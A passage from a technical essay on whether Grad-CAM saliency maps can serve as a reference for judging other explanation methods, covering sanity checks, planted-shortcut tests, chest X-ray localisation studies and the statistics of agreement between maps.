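words. For 20 words this is 0.45. The two lists share nothing in about 60% of cases, one word in 36% and two or more in fewer than 5%. For 200 words, the average drops to 0.045, so raw overlaps from texts of different lengths are not comparable.

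The baseline must also account for the fixed candidates. In the film review above, two random lists drawn from all nine words would share one word on average, while two drawn from the six that the candidates cover would share 1.5. A tester who used the first figure would mistake the extra overlap caused by the restriction to candidates for a failure to respond to the weights.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni showed participants n-grams instead of words. To compare such explanations, the tester can count the word positions they share, so that "truly great" and "truly great film" count as mostly the same. Counting positions also distinguishes repeated occurrences of the same word. Because n-grams vary in length, the tester has to estimate the overlap expected by chance through simulation, by drawing random sets of non-overlapping candidate n-grams of the same lengths and comparing them.

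### Randomising a convolutional text network

The weights test then has five steps:

1. For each text and a fixed class, store every filter's n-gram, pooled value and signed effect, along with the finished explanation.
2. Randomise the output layer and then any hidden dense layer, and compare the explanations after each. The n-grams and pooled values must be identical to the stored ones. If they are not, there is an error in the code.
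3. Randomise the filters and their biases too. The candidates can now change, and the overlap should fall further.
4. Replace the word vectors as well.
5. Repeat everything with at least 20 sets of random weights.

Steps 3 and 4 should be separate because pretrained word vectors contain much of the information a text classifier uses. Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, fed such vectors into encoders with random weights and trained only a simple classifier on top. On SST-2, the best random encoder reached 83.0% accuracy, and a trained encoder using the same type of vectors reached 83.5%. An explanation that changes little in step 3 may therefore reflect the word vectors rather than a fault in the saliency method. Random filters also tend to give their highest values to n-grams with long vectors, so some of the same words can remain in the explanation.

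The vectors belong in the test only if training changed them. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni kept theirs fixed, so step 3 already removes everything their network learned from the task. Jacovi and colleagues adjusted theirs during training, so a tester can first restore the original pretrained vectors, which removes only what training on the task added, and then try random ones.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used both variants to test sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations down into simpler features. They randomised language models, either keeping the trained word vectors or randomising those too. They drew random values with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix, which changed the arrangement of the weights but not their scale. Common quality scores for the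 autoencoders were often similar for trained and random models.

In a control, each token got a new random vector every time it appeared, and the scores for how well a language model could explain the features fell to about chance. This control would also be useful for saliency methods because it prevents a random filter from responding consistently to a particular word. When the random vectors stay fixed, "superb" looks the same to the network each time it occurs, so a random filter can still respond to it consistently.

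### Shuffling labels for texts

For the labels test, the tester shuffles the training labels once and trains a new network until it has memorised them, as with images. The tester should remove duplicate texts first, because shuffling may give them different labels, which no network can fit. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, and early stopping hinder memorisation, so the tester may have to turn them off.

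A small text network may still be unable to memorise a large training set. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's review classifier had about 113,000 trainable weights and was trained on 100,000 texts. It could more realistically memorise a few thousand. The network with true labels should then train on the same smaller set and start from the same word vectors.

This test retrains the filters on the shuffled labels, so they can detect different n-grams and the candidates are no longer fixed. This makes it more informative for Grad-CAM-Text than randomising only the dense layers.

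## Errors that remain after Grad-CAM has passed

A Grad-CAM map can change with a network's weights and still highlight the wrong part of an image. The randomised-weights test can miss this error because it compares two maps with each other, not with the evidence the network used. To find the remaining errors, researchers have built networks whose evidence they know in advance, and have compared maps with areas marked by radiologists.

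### Regions the network cannot use

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, trained a network that cannot use the bottom of an image. They removed the last pooling layer of a VGG-16, which left final feature maps of 14 by 14 cells. They fixed all weights from the bottom nine rows of cells at zero in the first dense layer, so the class scores depend only on the top five rows. Each of those cells covers a large area of the image, so pixels well below the fifth row of cells still affect the scores, but the lowest 54 of the 224 pixel rows (24% of the image) cannot. The network classified 66.5% of ImageNet validation images correctly, compared with 71.5% without the zeroed weights.

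Each test image shows two animals of the same class, one in the usable part and one in the unusable strip. Taimeskhanov and colleagues made 100 images by joining the top of one photograph to the bottom of another, and another 100 by having an image generator draw one animal stacked on another. They then divided the L2 norm of the map within the strip by the L2 norm of the whole map, which should give zero.

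| Method | Joined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| Score-CAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| HiResCAM | 0% | 0% |

Each percentage is the square root of the strip's share of the map's sum of squares, not its share of the brightness. A map with the same value everywhere would score $\sqrt{0.24}$, or 49%, and in a map that scores 22.7% the strip holds only about 5% of the sum of squares. Although the results varied a lot between images, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points for Grad-CAM on the joined photographs, the strip should be black in every map.

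Grad-CAM can highlight an animal that the network doesn't use because it averages each filter's gradient over the whole feature map, an error that HiResCAM avoids. Here, a filter for fur responds to both animals. The dense layers use only the top five of the 14 rows, but Grad-CAM applies the filter's average gradient to all of them. If that average is 0.5 and the filter's values are 2 on the upper animal and 4 on the lower one, the map shows 1 and 2, so the lower animal appears brighter even though the network doesn't use it.

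HiResCAM scored perfectly, but its maps were black in the bottom 61% of the image, although the network could use everything above the bottom 24%. Pixels between those two limits can still affect the network's output through the cells above them, so a black area in a HiResCAM map doesn't prove that the network ignored it.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a result for a simple untrained network with one convolutional layer, max pooling and one dense layer. The weights come from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\tau$, except that those for the lower half of the pooled maps are zero. If there are more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value at any position is at least

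$$\frac{V-20}{\sqrt V}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\,\lVert \mathbf m\rVert_2$$

where $V$ is the number of filters, $h\times w$ the size of a feature map before pooling, $h'\times w'$ its size afterwards, and $\mathbf m$ the patch of the image under the filter. The bound is above zero wherever the patch isn't black, even in the half that the network cannot use.

The average is positive only because the ReLU removes the negative sums, which random weights produce as often as positive ones. The theorem therefore provides little evidence about trained networks, and the experiment with the masked VGG-16 provides more.

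The randomised-weights test cannot detect this error. New dense weights change the average gradients, so the whole map changes, including the part in the unusable strip. Taimeskhanov and colleagues note that Grad-CAM passes the sanity checks. The result applies more to networks like VGG-16 than to standard ResNets, where averaging the gradients changes nothing at the last convolutional layer.

Developers can also train a network deliberately so that its Grad-CAM maps mislead.

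### A highlight where the marker would have been

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026), a textbook produced with an AI model, tests Grad-CAM with a planted shortcut. The task is to tell cats from automobiles in small colour photographs, with 300 training images per class. One network learned from the original images. For a second network, a white square of 5 by 5 pixels covered the top left corner of every automobile image in the training set, but no cat image.

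The second network learned the shortcut. It reached 98.0% accuracy on test images with the marker but only 63.0% on clean ones, while the original network scored 83.5% with the marker and 86.5% without it. Birchfield then counted how often the brightest point of a map fell inside the 5 by 5 corner.

| Network | Test images | Plain gradient | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | With marker | 0% | 0% |
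| Shortcut | With marker | 96% | 100% |
| Shortcut | Clean | 56% | 92% |

The results with the marker clearly favour Grad-CAM. It found the shortcut every time, and the zero for the original network shows that a white square alone doesn't attract the highlight.

The clean images are harder to interpret. Birchfield counts the 92% in Grad-CAM's favour, arguing that the network still depends on that corner when it is empty and that averaging the gradients suppresses pixel noise. If so, Grad-CAM could be very useful to an auditor, because a bright, empty corner in nine out of ten maps would point to a shortcut even if none of the auditor's images contained the marker.

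But a Grad-CAM map is supposed to show which parts of *this* image raised the score. A clean image has no marker, and the road or sky in its corner probably did little to raise the "automobile" score. If so, Grad-CAM put its brightest point in the wrong place in 92% of clean images. The plain gradient is easier to defend because it shows where a small change would alter the score, and brightening the corner may well alter it.

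The published figures don't show which reading is right. They give the position of the brightest point but not how bright it is, so a faint peak in a nearly blank map counts as much as a strong one. They also don't separate out the images that the network classified as cats, for which the missing marker was evidence. Replacing the corner of each clean image with the corner of another clean image would help distinguish the two readings. If the score stays the same, the content of the corner didn't matter and the highlight is an error.

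The experiment used one small network for each condition, and results with planted evidence may not hold elsewhere. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, warns that a method that recovers a known ground truth on artificial data may not do so on real data.

### Shortcuts nobody was looking for

Birchfield knew where the marker was and cautions that the maps help only people who know to check. Two studies led by Adebayo examined what happens when people don't know what is wrong with a network. Neither tested Grad-CAM, so their findings apply more to the use of saliency maps in general than to Grad-CAM.

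*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) introduced four kinds of fault and examined the maps from about 15 methods, including plain gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and guided backpropagation.

| Fault | Result |
|---|---|
| All training birds on a sky background, all dogs on bamboo forest | The maps highlighted the background |
| 10% of training labels flipped | Maps of mislabelled images looked much as they did when the label was correct (SSIM 0.73 to 0.99) |
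| Weights reset to random values from the top layer down | Guided backpropagation and similar methods hardly changed while the upper layers were random |
| Images of a kind the network had not been trained on | Maps often looked like those of a suitable network, but the pixel rankings were mostly unrelated |

The maps thus revealed the background shortcut but not the wrong labels. They may still have been faithful, because a network can use the same part of a photograph to answer "dog" or, after learning a wrong label, "bird". A correct map of where the evidence lies would then be the same in both cases.

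In the same study, 54 people rated whether a classifier of dog breeds was ready for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). With gradient maps, the median rating was 4 for a sound network and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds. With integrated gradients, it was 3 for both. Participants rejected the other faulty networks more firmly, but mainly because they saw wrong predictions. Some participants did not reject the network that relied on backgrounds even when the maps correctly highlighted the background.

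Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted three signals: a hospital tag, stripes and a blurred background. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. They compared each map with an ideal map that marked only the planted signal. The table gives the SSIM for the tag, on images containing it.

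| Method | Bone age: network relies on tag | Bone age: network ignores tag | Dogs: network relies on tag | Dogs: network ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

A useful method would score high only for the networks that rely on the tag. On the dog photographs, the scores barely differed between networks that relied on the tag and the one that ignored it, and the gradient map was closer to the ideal map for the network that ignored it. Some of this similarity to the ideal map may come from SSIM, because the ideal map is black almost everywhere. Guided backpropagation fails the sanity checks but matched the ideal map best, probably because a tag has sharp edges.

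None of the methods reliably revealed a reliance on the blurred background. They also didn't reveal a reliance on the tag or the stripes when the images being explained lacked that signal, as was the case when Grad-CAM highlighted Birchfield's empty corner. Grad-CAM would probably be unreliable for blur too, because a heatmap shows where the evidence is but not what it consists of. A highlighted background could mean that the network uses its colour, its content or its blur.

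A study with 200 participants gave similar results. When nobody had told them about possible spurious signals, no type of explanation led them to reject the faulty networks conclusively. When they knew what to look for, the median rating with SmoothGrad was still 3 out of 5. Only TCAV, which tests a network's dependence on a concept that the user names, led them to reject the faulty network. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, however, that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown spurious correlations, and proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this task.

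### Chest X-rays: a poor map or a poor model

Radiologists can mark where a disease is visible on a medical image, and researchers can check whether the maps highlight the same place. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) combined this check with the randomised-weights test, using two sets of chest X-rays, one for pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and one for pneumonia.

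A method passed the localisation test if it located the disease better than an average mask, which is the average of all marked regions in the training and validation images. It passed the weights test if the SSIM after full randomisation fell below the average SSIM of maps from different images. It passed the repeatability test if the maps from two separately trained networks of the same design had an SSIM above 0.5. The table shows five of the eight methods, with the result for pneumothorax first and pneumonia second. XRAI is a version of integrated gradients that scores whole regions instead of pixels.

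| Method | Localisation | Random weights | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Fail / fail | Pass / pass | Fail / pass |
| Gradient | Fail / fail | Fail / pass | Fail / fail |
| Guided backpropagation | Fail / fail | Pass / pass | Fail / pass |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Fail / fail | Pass / pass | Pass / pass |
| XRAI | Pass / pass | Fail / fail | Pass / pass |

Grad-CAM depended on the weights in both datasets, but it located pneumonia less accurately than an average mask that is the same for every patient. For pneumothorax, the two did not differ significantly. XRAI located disease best but did not pass the weights test, so sensitivity to the weights and agreement with radiologists are separate properties.

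Grad-CAM's pass is weak evidence, because Arun and colleagues based it on the fully randomised network, a test that guided backpropagation also passed. The repeatability threshold of 0.5 is arbitrary, and maps from two networks may differ because the networks use different evidence. In Grad-CAM's favour, its maps located disease significantly better for trained networks than for random ones in both datasets.

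Arun and colleagues recommend using a network trained to detect or outline disease when its location matters. On pneumothorax, such a network scored 0.404 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.142 for the average mask and 0.224 for XRAI. The advice is sensible, but the localisation test can't show whether Grad-CAM's maps were faithful. Arun and colleagues point out that a chest tube suggests a pneumothorax, although much of the tube may lie outside the marked region. If a network relies on the tube, a correct map highlights the tube and fails the test.

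*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) set a more realistic standard for localisation by including human performance. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, and a separate group outlined the same findings as a human benchmark. Saporta and colleagues compared the benchmark outlines and the maps from seven saliency methods with the two radiologists' outlines. They included only X-rays in which the network had correctly detected the finding, so classification errors did not count against the maps.

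Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but on average its overlap with the outlines was 26.6% lower than the benchmark radiologists' (95% confidence interval 18.1% to 35.0%). Its brightest point fell inside the outline 29.4% less often than the point the radiologists chose (15.0% to 43.2%). The gap was largest for lung lesions, at 76.2% for overlap and 65.9% for the brightest point. For two findings, collapsed lung tissue and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), Grad-CAM overlapped with the outlines better than the radiologists did.

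In these results, Grad-CAM did worst on small findings and complicated shapes, as one would expect from a coarse grid even if the network uses the right part of the image. But its maps were also more accurate when the network was more confident, which suggests that some poor maps correctly show a network that had found little evidence of the disease itself.

The network detected medical devices such as tubes and pacemakers very well, with an AUROC of 0.969, but Grad-CAM's brightest point fell on the device in only 35.7% of cases. (AUROC is the probability that the network gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one.) The network may have recognised the device correctly while the coarse map's peak fell beside a thin tube. Or it may have used other signs that a patient was seriously ill and likely to have a device. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult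 to tell whether the error comes from the model or the saliency method.

Changing the image can help show whether the error is in the model or the map. If the map highlights a shoulder instead of the lung, a tester can replace the shoulder with one from another patient's X-ray. A clear fall in the score suggests that the network used the shoulder, so the error is in the model. If the score falls only when the tester alters the lung, the map is wrong. As in any removal test, the altered image must still look natural.

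Another option is a network whose design makes the contribution of each region known. *MedicalPatchNet* classifies patches of the X-ray separately and combines the results. Its average AUROC on the ten findings was 0.907, compared with 0.908 for a conventional network. A poor match between its patch scores and a radiologist's outline is evidence about the model itself, because the scores don't come from a separate saliency method.

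### Close agreement with doctors

Some medical studies report much better results for Grad-CAM. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists reviewed 912 CT images. The maps had an average overlap of 0.72 with the tumour outlines, where 1 is a perfect match, and the brightest point fell on the tumour in 91% of cases. The maps missed tumours or highlighted them too weakly in only three to five images, and these tumours were mostly very small or faint. These results show that Grad-CAM can locate disease well when the network has learned to recognise it.

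The radiologists' accuracy rose from 96.7% without the maps to 99.9% with them, and they needed about 25% less time. But they read every scan first without the map and then with it. Some of the improvement may come from seeing the same scan twice, and some from learning the network's prediction. Comparing these results with a second reading without maps, or with only the network's prediction, would show how much the maps contributed.

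*PulmoX-Net* reports that clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps of chest X-rays and found that 95% matched the expected region at least partly. They rated the maps' plausibility at 4.39 out of 5 on average. However, the sample contained only correctly classified images, and a partial match is a lenient standard for a coarse map. The clinicians also found that 9% of the maps highlighted artefacts. These maps may be the most informative, because the network may have reached the right answer for the wrong reason, but a plausibility rating cannot show whether the network relied on the artefact or the map is wrong.

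## Deciding whether Grad-CAM can serve as the reference

The argument for using Grad-CAM as the reference because of the sanity checks has several steps:

1. Grad-CAM passed the checks.
2. Its maps therefore depend on what the network has learned.
3. They therefore show what the network used for its prediction.
4. Another explanation agrees with them.
5. That explanation is therefore faithful too.

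Passing the sanity checks shows that Grad-CAM's maps depend on the network's weights, at least for the networks tested. But a map can depend on the weights and still be wrong, so agreement with Grad-CAM doesn't show that another explanation is correct.

### What a pass adds

Even random noise passes the weights test, and Grad-CAM passes it despite having highlighted an animal that an altered VGG-16 could not use. Adebayo and colleagues conclude only that one can safely reject a method for a task if its maps stay the same under a change that matters for that task. They call their paper a step towards more rigorous evaluation, "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

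A pass is still some evidence of faithfulness, and it is stronger evidence when fewer unfaithful methods also pass. Suppose half of the available methods are faithful enough for a task, and all of these pass. If a fifth of the unfaithful methods also pass, the probability that a passing method is faithful rises from 50% to $0.5/(0.5+0.1)$, or 83%. If four fifths of them pass, it rises only to 56%, and if all of them pass, it stays at 50%. A test that checks only whether the maps change when every weight is random is close to this last case, because the maps changed to some degree for every method that Hedström and colleagues tested. The first steps of the cascade provide better evidence because they exclude more methods.

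### How errors carry over

Let $a$ be the correlation between the Grad-CAM map and the truth, meaning the map that a perfect method would produce. Let $b$ be the correlation between a candidate explanation and the Grad-CAM map. The candidate's correlation with the truth, $r$, then lies within these limits:

$$ab-\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}\ \le\ r\ \le\ ab+\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

If both $a$ and $b$ are 0.7, this is 0.49 ± 0.51, so $r$ can be anything from −0.02 to 1.

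The limits come from the angles between maps. If we subtract each map's average and scale the result to length 1, we can treat each map as a vector. The correlation of two maps is then the cosine of the angle between their vectors, so a correlation of 0.7 is an angle of about 45.6°. If the truth and the candidate each correlate 0.7 with Grad-CAM, they can coincide, with a correlation of 1, or lie on opposite sides of Grad-CAM, about 91.1° apart, with a correlation of −0.02.

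Four cells are enough for an example:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Candidate | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Grad-CAM correlates at 0.71 with each of the other two maps, but those two maps correlate at exactly 0 with each other. Grad-CAM wrongly gives some weight to cell 3, and the candidate also does this while missing the real evidence in cell 2.

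If the candidate's departures from Grad-CAM are unrelated to Grad-CAM's errors, the result is $ab$, the middle of the range. Even then, two correlations of 0.7 give only 0.49. The lower limit is above zero only if $a^2+b^2>1$.

| Grad-CAM and truth | Candidate and Grad-CAM | Candidate and truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.62 to 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.32 to 0.94 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.02 to 1.00 |
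| 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.47 to 0.89 |
| 0.254 | 0.9 | −0.19 to 0.65 |

The formula holds for Pearson and Spearman correlations, and for their averages over the same images. Kendall's tau has tighter limits. If the candidate and the truth each have a tau of 0.7 with the reference, each orders 15% of pairs differently from it. The candidate and the truth can then differ on at most 30% of pairs, so their tau is at least 0.4.

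The last row uses the correlation that Selvaraju and colleagues measured between Grad-CAM and occlusion maps. If the occlusion maps were the truth, an explanation identical to Grad-CAM would have a correlation of only 0.254 with them. But $a$ is unknown for ordinary networks.

Low agreement is just as hard to interpret. A candidate that correlates at 0.3 with Grad-CAM may correlate at 0.89 with the truth, and so be better than Grad-CAM. On the altered VGG-16, HiResCAM correctly left the unusable strip black, while Grad-CAM++ highlighted it, as Grad-CAM did. Scoring by agreement with Grad-CAM would have penalised HiResCAM for being correct and raised Grad-CAM++'s score for making the same error as Grad-CAM. An online catalogue of evaluation measures from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, includes a similar warning that validating one method with another may pass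 on biases that both share.

### Who uses Grad-CAM as the reference, and why

The DFKI catalogue gives Shapley values and occlusion as the usual references, and does not mention Grad-CAM as one. (A Shapley value is a feature's average effect on the output over all combinations of the other features.) Researchers more often use Grad-CAM to represent the network itself, for instance in comparisons with human attention. *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas* (2023) gives four reasons for choosing it, none of which concerns faithfulness: earlier comparisons used it most often, it works with many convolutional networks, it is fairly simple to implement, and it is fast.

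The study always computed the map for the correct class, even when the network chose another. If the network mistook a lighthouse for an oil rig, the map showed the evidence for "lighthouse". It is legitimate to look for that evidence, but the map doesn't explain why the network chose "oil rig".

Selvaraju and colleagues made a similar comparison for a network that answers questions about images. On 1,374 question-image pairs, Grad-CAM maps had a correlation of 0.136 with maps of where people looked. If Grad-CAM's correlation with the evidence the network used were 0.7, the correlation between that evidence and human attention could be anywhere from −0.61 to 0.80, so the 0.136 is weak evidence of whether people and the network relied on the same areas.

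For text, a literature search up to 2026 found no study that scored other explanations by their agreement with Grad-CAM. *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* tested Grad-CAM-Text as one of nine candidates. *Towards Grad-CAM Based Explainability in a Legal Text Processing Pipeline* measured the overlap between two networks' Grad-CAM maps for the same sentence to see whether the networks rely on the same words.

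*Does Federated Training Degrade Explainability?* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison between deepfake detectors. It takes the top 20% of each map and divides the area where two maps overlap by the total area they cover. Two unrelated maps would score about 0.11. It measures faithfulness separately, by masking the highlighted regions and recording how much the detector's confidence falls. Measuring the two separately is sensible because two detectors can have matching maps that are both wrong.

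### Grad-CAM as a reasonable default

Supporters of Grad-CAM can argue that researchers need a common point of comparison, and that a method that passed the checks is a better choice than one that failed. The checks exclude methods that work much like edge detectors, and some later tests also favour Grad-CAM. *F-Fidelity* (2024) measures how the output changes when parts of the input are removed, and Grad-CAM did better on it than the plain gradient, which also passes the checks. On a set of small photographs, removing the parts that Grad-CAM ranked as important had a larger effect (0.229, compared with 0.202 for the gradient), and removing the parts it ranked as unimportant had a smaller one (0.055, compared with 0.105).

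Practitioners' habits are another reason to agree on a default, which would at least prevent people from choosing whichever map they like best. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods, and 21 had often seen them disagree. In a follow-up study, participants saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which one they would rely on. In 86% of responses, they used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

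This is a good reason to include Grad-CAM in every comparison, but not to treat its maps as correct. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* recommends benchmarking Grad-CAM++ and other methods against Grad-CAM on the same model. It also recommends testing Grad-CAM itself with sanity checks, insertion and deletion tests, and a check that its maps are stable across hospitals. Because Grad-CAM is tested too, a new method can outscore it, which would be impossible if the score were agreement with Grad-CAM.

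### The checks as a filter

Binder and colleagues would use the weights test only as a yes-or-no check and choose among the remaining methods by other means. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) likewise describes sanity checks as tests of basic properties that any method must have. On this view, passing only qualifies Grad-CAM for further testing. This view fits the logic of the checks best, but it requires other tests to identify the better method.

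The usual tests are deletion and insertion. Deletion replaces the highest-scoring pixels with a neutral or blurred version, a few at a time, and averages the predicted probability over all steps, so lower is better. Insertion starts from the neutral version, restores the highest-scoring pixels first, and averages the same probability, so higher is better. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), Grad-CAM scored 0.081 on deletion and 0.888 on insertion over 200 images, compared with 0.110 and 0.774 for Grad-CAM++. It also clearly beat a random control. The Grad-CAM++ maps looked better, with tight highlights on the fingers, but the network apparently used the whole hand.

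These tests have weaknesses too. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) optimised maps for the insertion score. These maps scored higher than those of all the other methods but were fragmented and noisy. When they switched off the internal channels that had supported the original prediction, the maps kept about 80% of their score. The selected pixels had produced the right class by a different route through the network. Grad-CAM isn't optimised for insertion, so this problem mainly affects candidates that are. They could beat Grad-CAM on insertion without explaining the original prediction any better.

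*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) found that all the faithfulness measures it tested were poor predictors of how useful the maps were in practice, so a map with a good score may still not help anyone. There are also many measures to choose from. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) sorted the measures in 362 publications into 41 groups. A tester who chooses a measure after seeing the results can probably find one that favours Grad-CAM, so the tester has to choose it beforehand.

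### Scoring no method by another

Neely and colleagues reject agreement between explanation methods as a test of quality. The test assumes that an explanation gets worse the further it departs from a single ideal ranking, but several rankings may summarise a network equally well. Their results also show that agreement can vary widely between networks. On the same film reviews, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT had a Kendall's tau of 0.87 for a recurrent network but only 0.05 for a transformer. With integrated gradients as the reference, DeepLIFT would have scored well on the first network and poorly on the second.

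Krishna and colleagues found similar variation among six methods, which did not include Grad-CAM. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored whole segments. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, compared pixel by pixel, had a correlation of 0.001. The amount of disagreement therefore depends partly on the size of the units being compared, which is another reason to compare Grad-CAM maps on their coarse grid.

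Some of their figures for text exaggerate the disagreement. For news articles, they compared the top 11 words from each pair of methods and counted a match only if a word had the same position in both lists. Most pairs scored below 0.1, which they describe as disagreement on over 90% of the top words. But two lists of the same 11 words in random order would score only 1/11, or 0.09, on average. When they counted shared words regardless of position, scores reached 0.61.

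Sarpong and Commey cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no method of this kind can meet a small set of reasonable requirements all at once. Choosing a method therefore means choosing which requirements to give up, and two methods can disagree without either being wrong.

The objection is strongest for networks where Grad-CAM is only an approximation. In some networks, the final layers make Grad-CAM's values exact, either in the map before the ReLU or in the filter effects of Grad-CAM-Text. Another explanation that claims to measure the same contributions is then wrong if it differs from those values. An explanation that measures the effect of removing a word may still differ from them and be right.

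### Hybrid documents as a test with a known answer

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, created a test for text in which the location of the evidence is roughly known. They split test documents into sentences, shuffled the sentences and joined them ten at a time into hybrid documents. If the network classified a hybrid as "electronics", the word that the explanation method scored highest should come from a document about electronics. They discarded hybrids whose predicted class matched none of the sentences.

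The table shows how often the top word came from the right class. The network was convolutional, with max pooling and a single dense layer. LIMSSE is a version of LIME that samples short stretches of text.

| Method | Yelp reviews, 2 classes | Newsgroup posts, 20 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Random word | 0.66 | 0.21 |
| Occlusion of single words | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Gradient times word vector, from the class score | 0.86 | 0.89 |
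| Gradient times word vector, from the probability | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| LIMSSE, from the probability | 0.94 | 0.90 |

Poerner and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM-Text. It should do well on this network, where its filter effects are exact, but this would need to be tested.

On the Yelp reviews, explaining the predicted probability worked much better than explaining the class score. Poerner and colleagues suggest that a two-class network has little need to keep the classes separate, so evidence for "positive" can also act by lowering the "negative" score. Explaining the positive score alone would miss that evidence, so Grad-CAM-Text should explain the difference between the two scores on two-class networks.

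Occlusion did worse than random words on the Yelp reviews. Methods that remove part of a text at a time can miss evidence when the remaining text contains more of it, as is often the case with reviews. Occlusion would therefore be a poor second reference for such a network.

The test is inexact because a positive review may contain a negative sentence, so Poerner and colleagues trust the comparison between methods more than the absolute figures. Topics suit the test better than sentiment, since a random word is right only 21% of the time for topics, compared with 66% for sentiment. With 200 hybrid reviews, a method would need a hit rate of about 73% to stand out clearly from the random rate, though a smaller margin would be enough with more reviews.

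*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* describes an image test that arranges several images in a grid and checks whether the map for a class falls on the cell containing that class.

### A procedure for the model at hand

1. **State the task.** Write down which class score the explanations concern, which layer Grad-CAM uses, and whether the question is what supplied the score or what would happen without it. For a transformer, describe the variant in full, since Wall and colleagues found that "Grad-CAM" covers several different calculations. Check whether the network's design makes Grad-CAM exact.
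2. **Run both sanity checks on this model.** A pass on Inception v3 in 2018 does not cover a new network. *AgroVisNet* (2026), a study of crop diseases, follows this advice in part: it randomised the last layers of its own network and found that the Grad-CAM maps became almost uniform. If retraining on shuffled labels is too expensive, report that only the weights test was run.
3. **Add deletion and insertion tests.** Include random maps as smooth as Grad-CAM's, and test the candidates in the same way.
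4. **Add a test with a known answer.** Use hybrid documents for text and image grids or planted evidence for pictures.
5. **Use a second reference of a different kind.** Grad-CAM++ is too similar to Grad-CAM. KernelSHAP or LIMSSE would suit a text network, because they use only its outputs. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) uses simple linear classifiers, whose word weights anyone can read, to identify evidence in texts. Trained on the true labels, such a classifier shows which words predict the class in the data. To approximate what the network does, it should learn from the network's predictions instead.
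6. **Report agreement as agreement.** A suitable claim would be: "On 500 reviews, the explanation shared six of its top ten words with Grad-CAM-Text on average, where random lists would share one." Calling the explanation "60% faithful" would not be justified.

Some known answers apply only to a particular question about the model. *Simplifying the explanation of deep neural networks with sufficient and necessary feature-sets* (2020) reports that LIME gave a low score to the word "can" although no max-pooling filter had selected it, and concludes that the word had no impact on the output. The word contributed nothing to the pooled values, but removing it could still have changed which words the filters selected. LIME's score is therefore an error only if the question is which words contributed to the class score.

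Any of these results should stop the use of Grad-CAM as the reference for the task:

- After the output layer is randomised, the maps are still as similar to the originals as the maps of two well-trained networks are to each other.
- Grad-CAM does no better than smooth random maps in the deletion test, or no better than chance in the test with a known answer.
- A candidate clearly beats Grad-CAM in both of these tests. Scoring it by agreement would then penalise it for being better.
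- The second reference ranks the candidates in a different order, and the other tests don't show which order is right.
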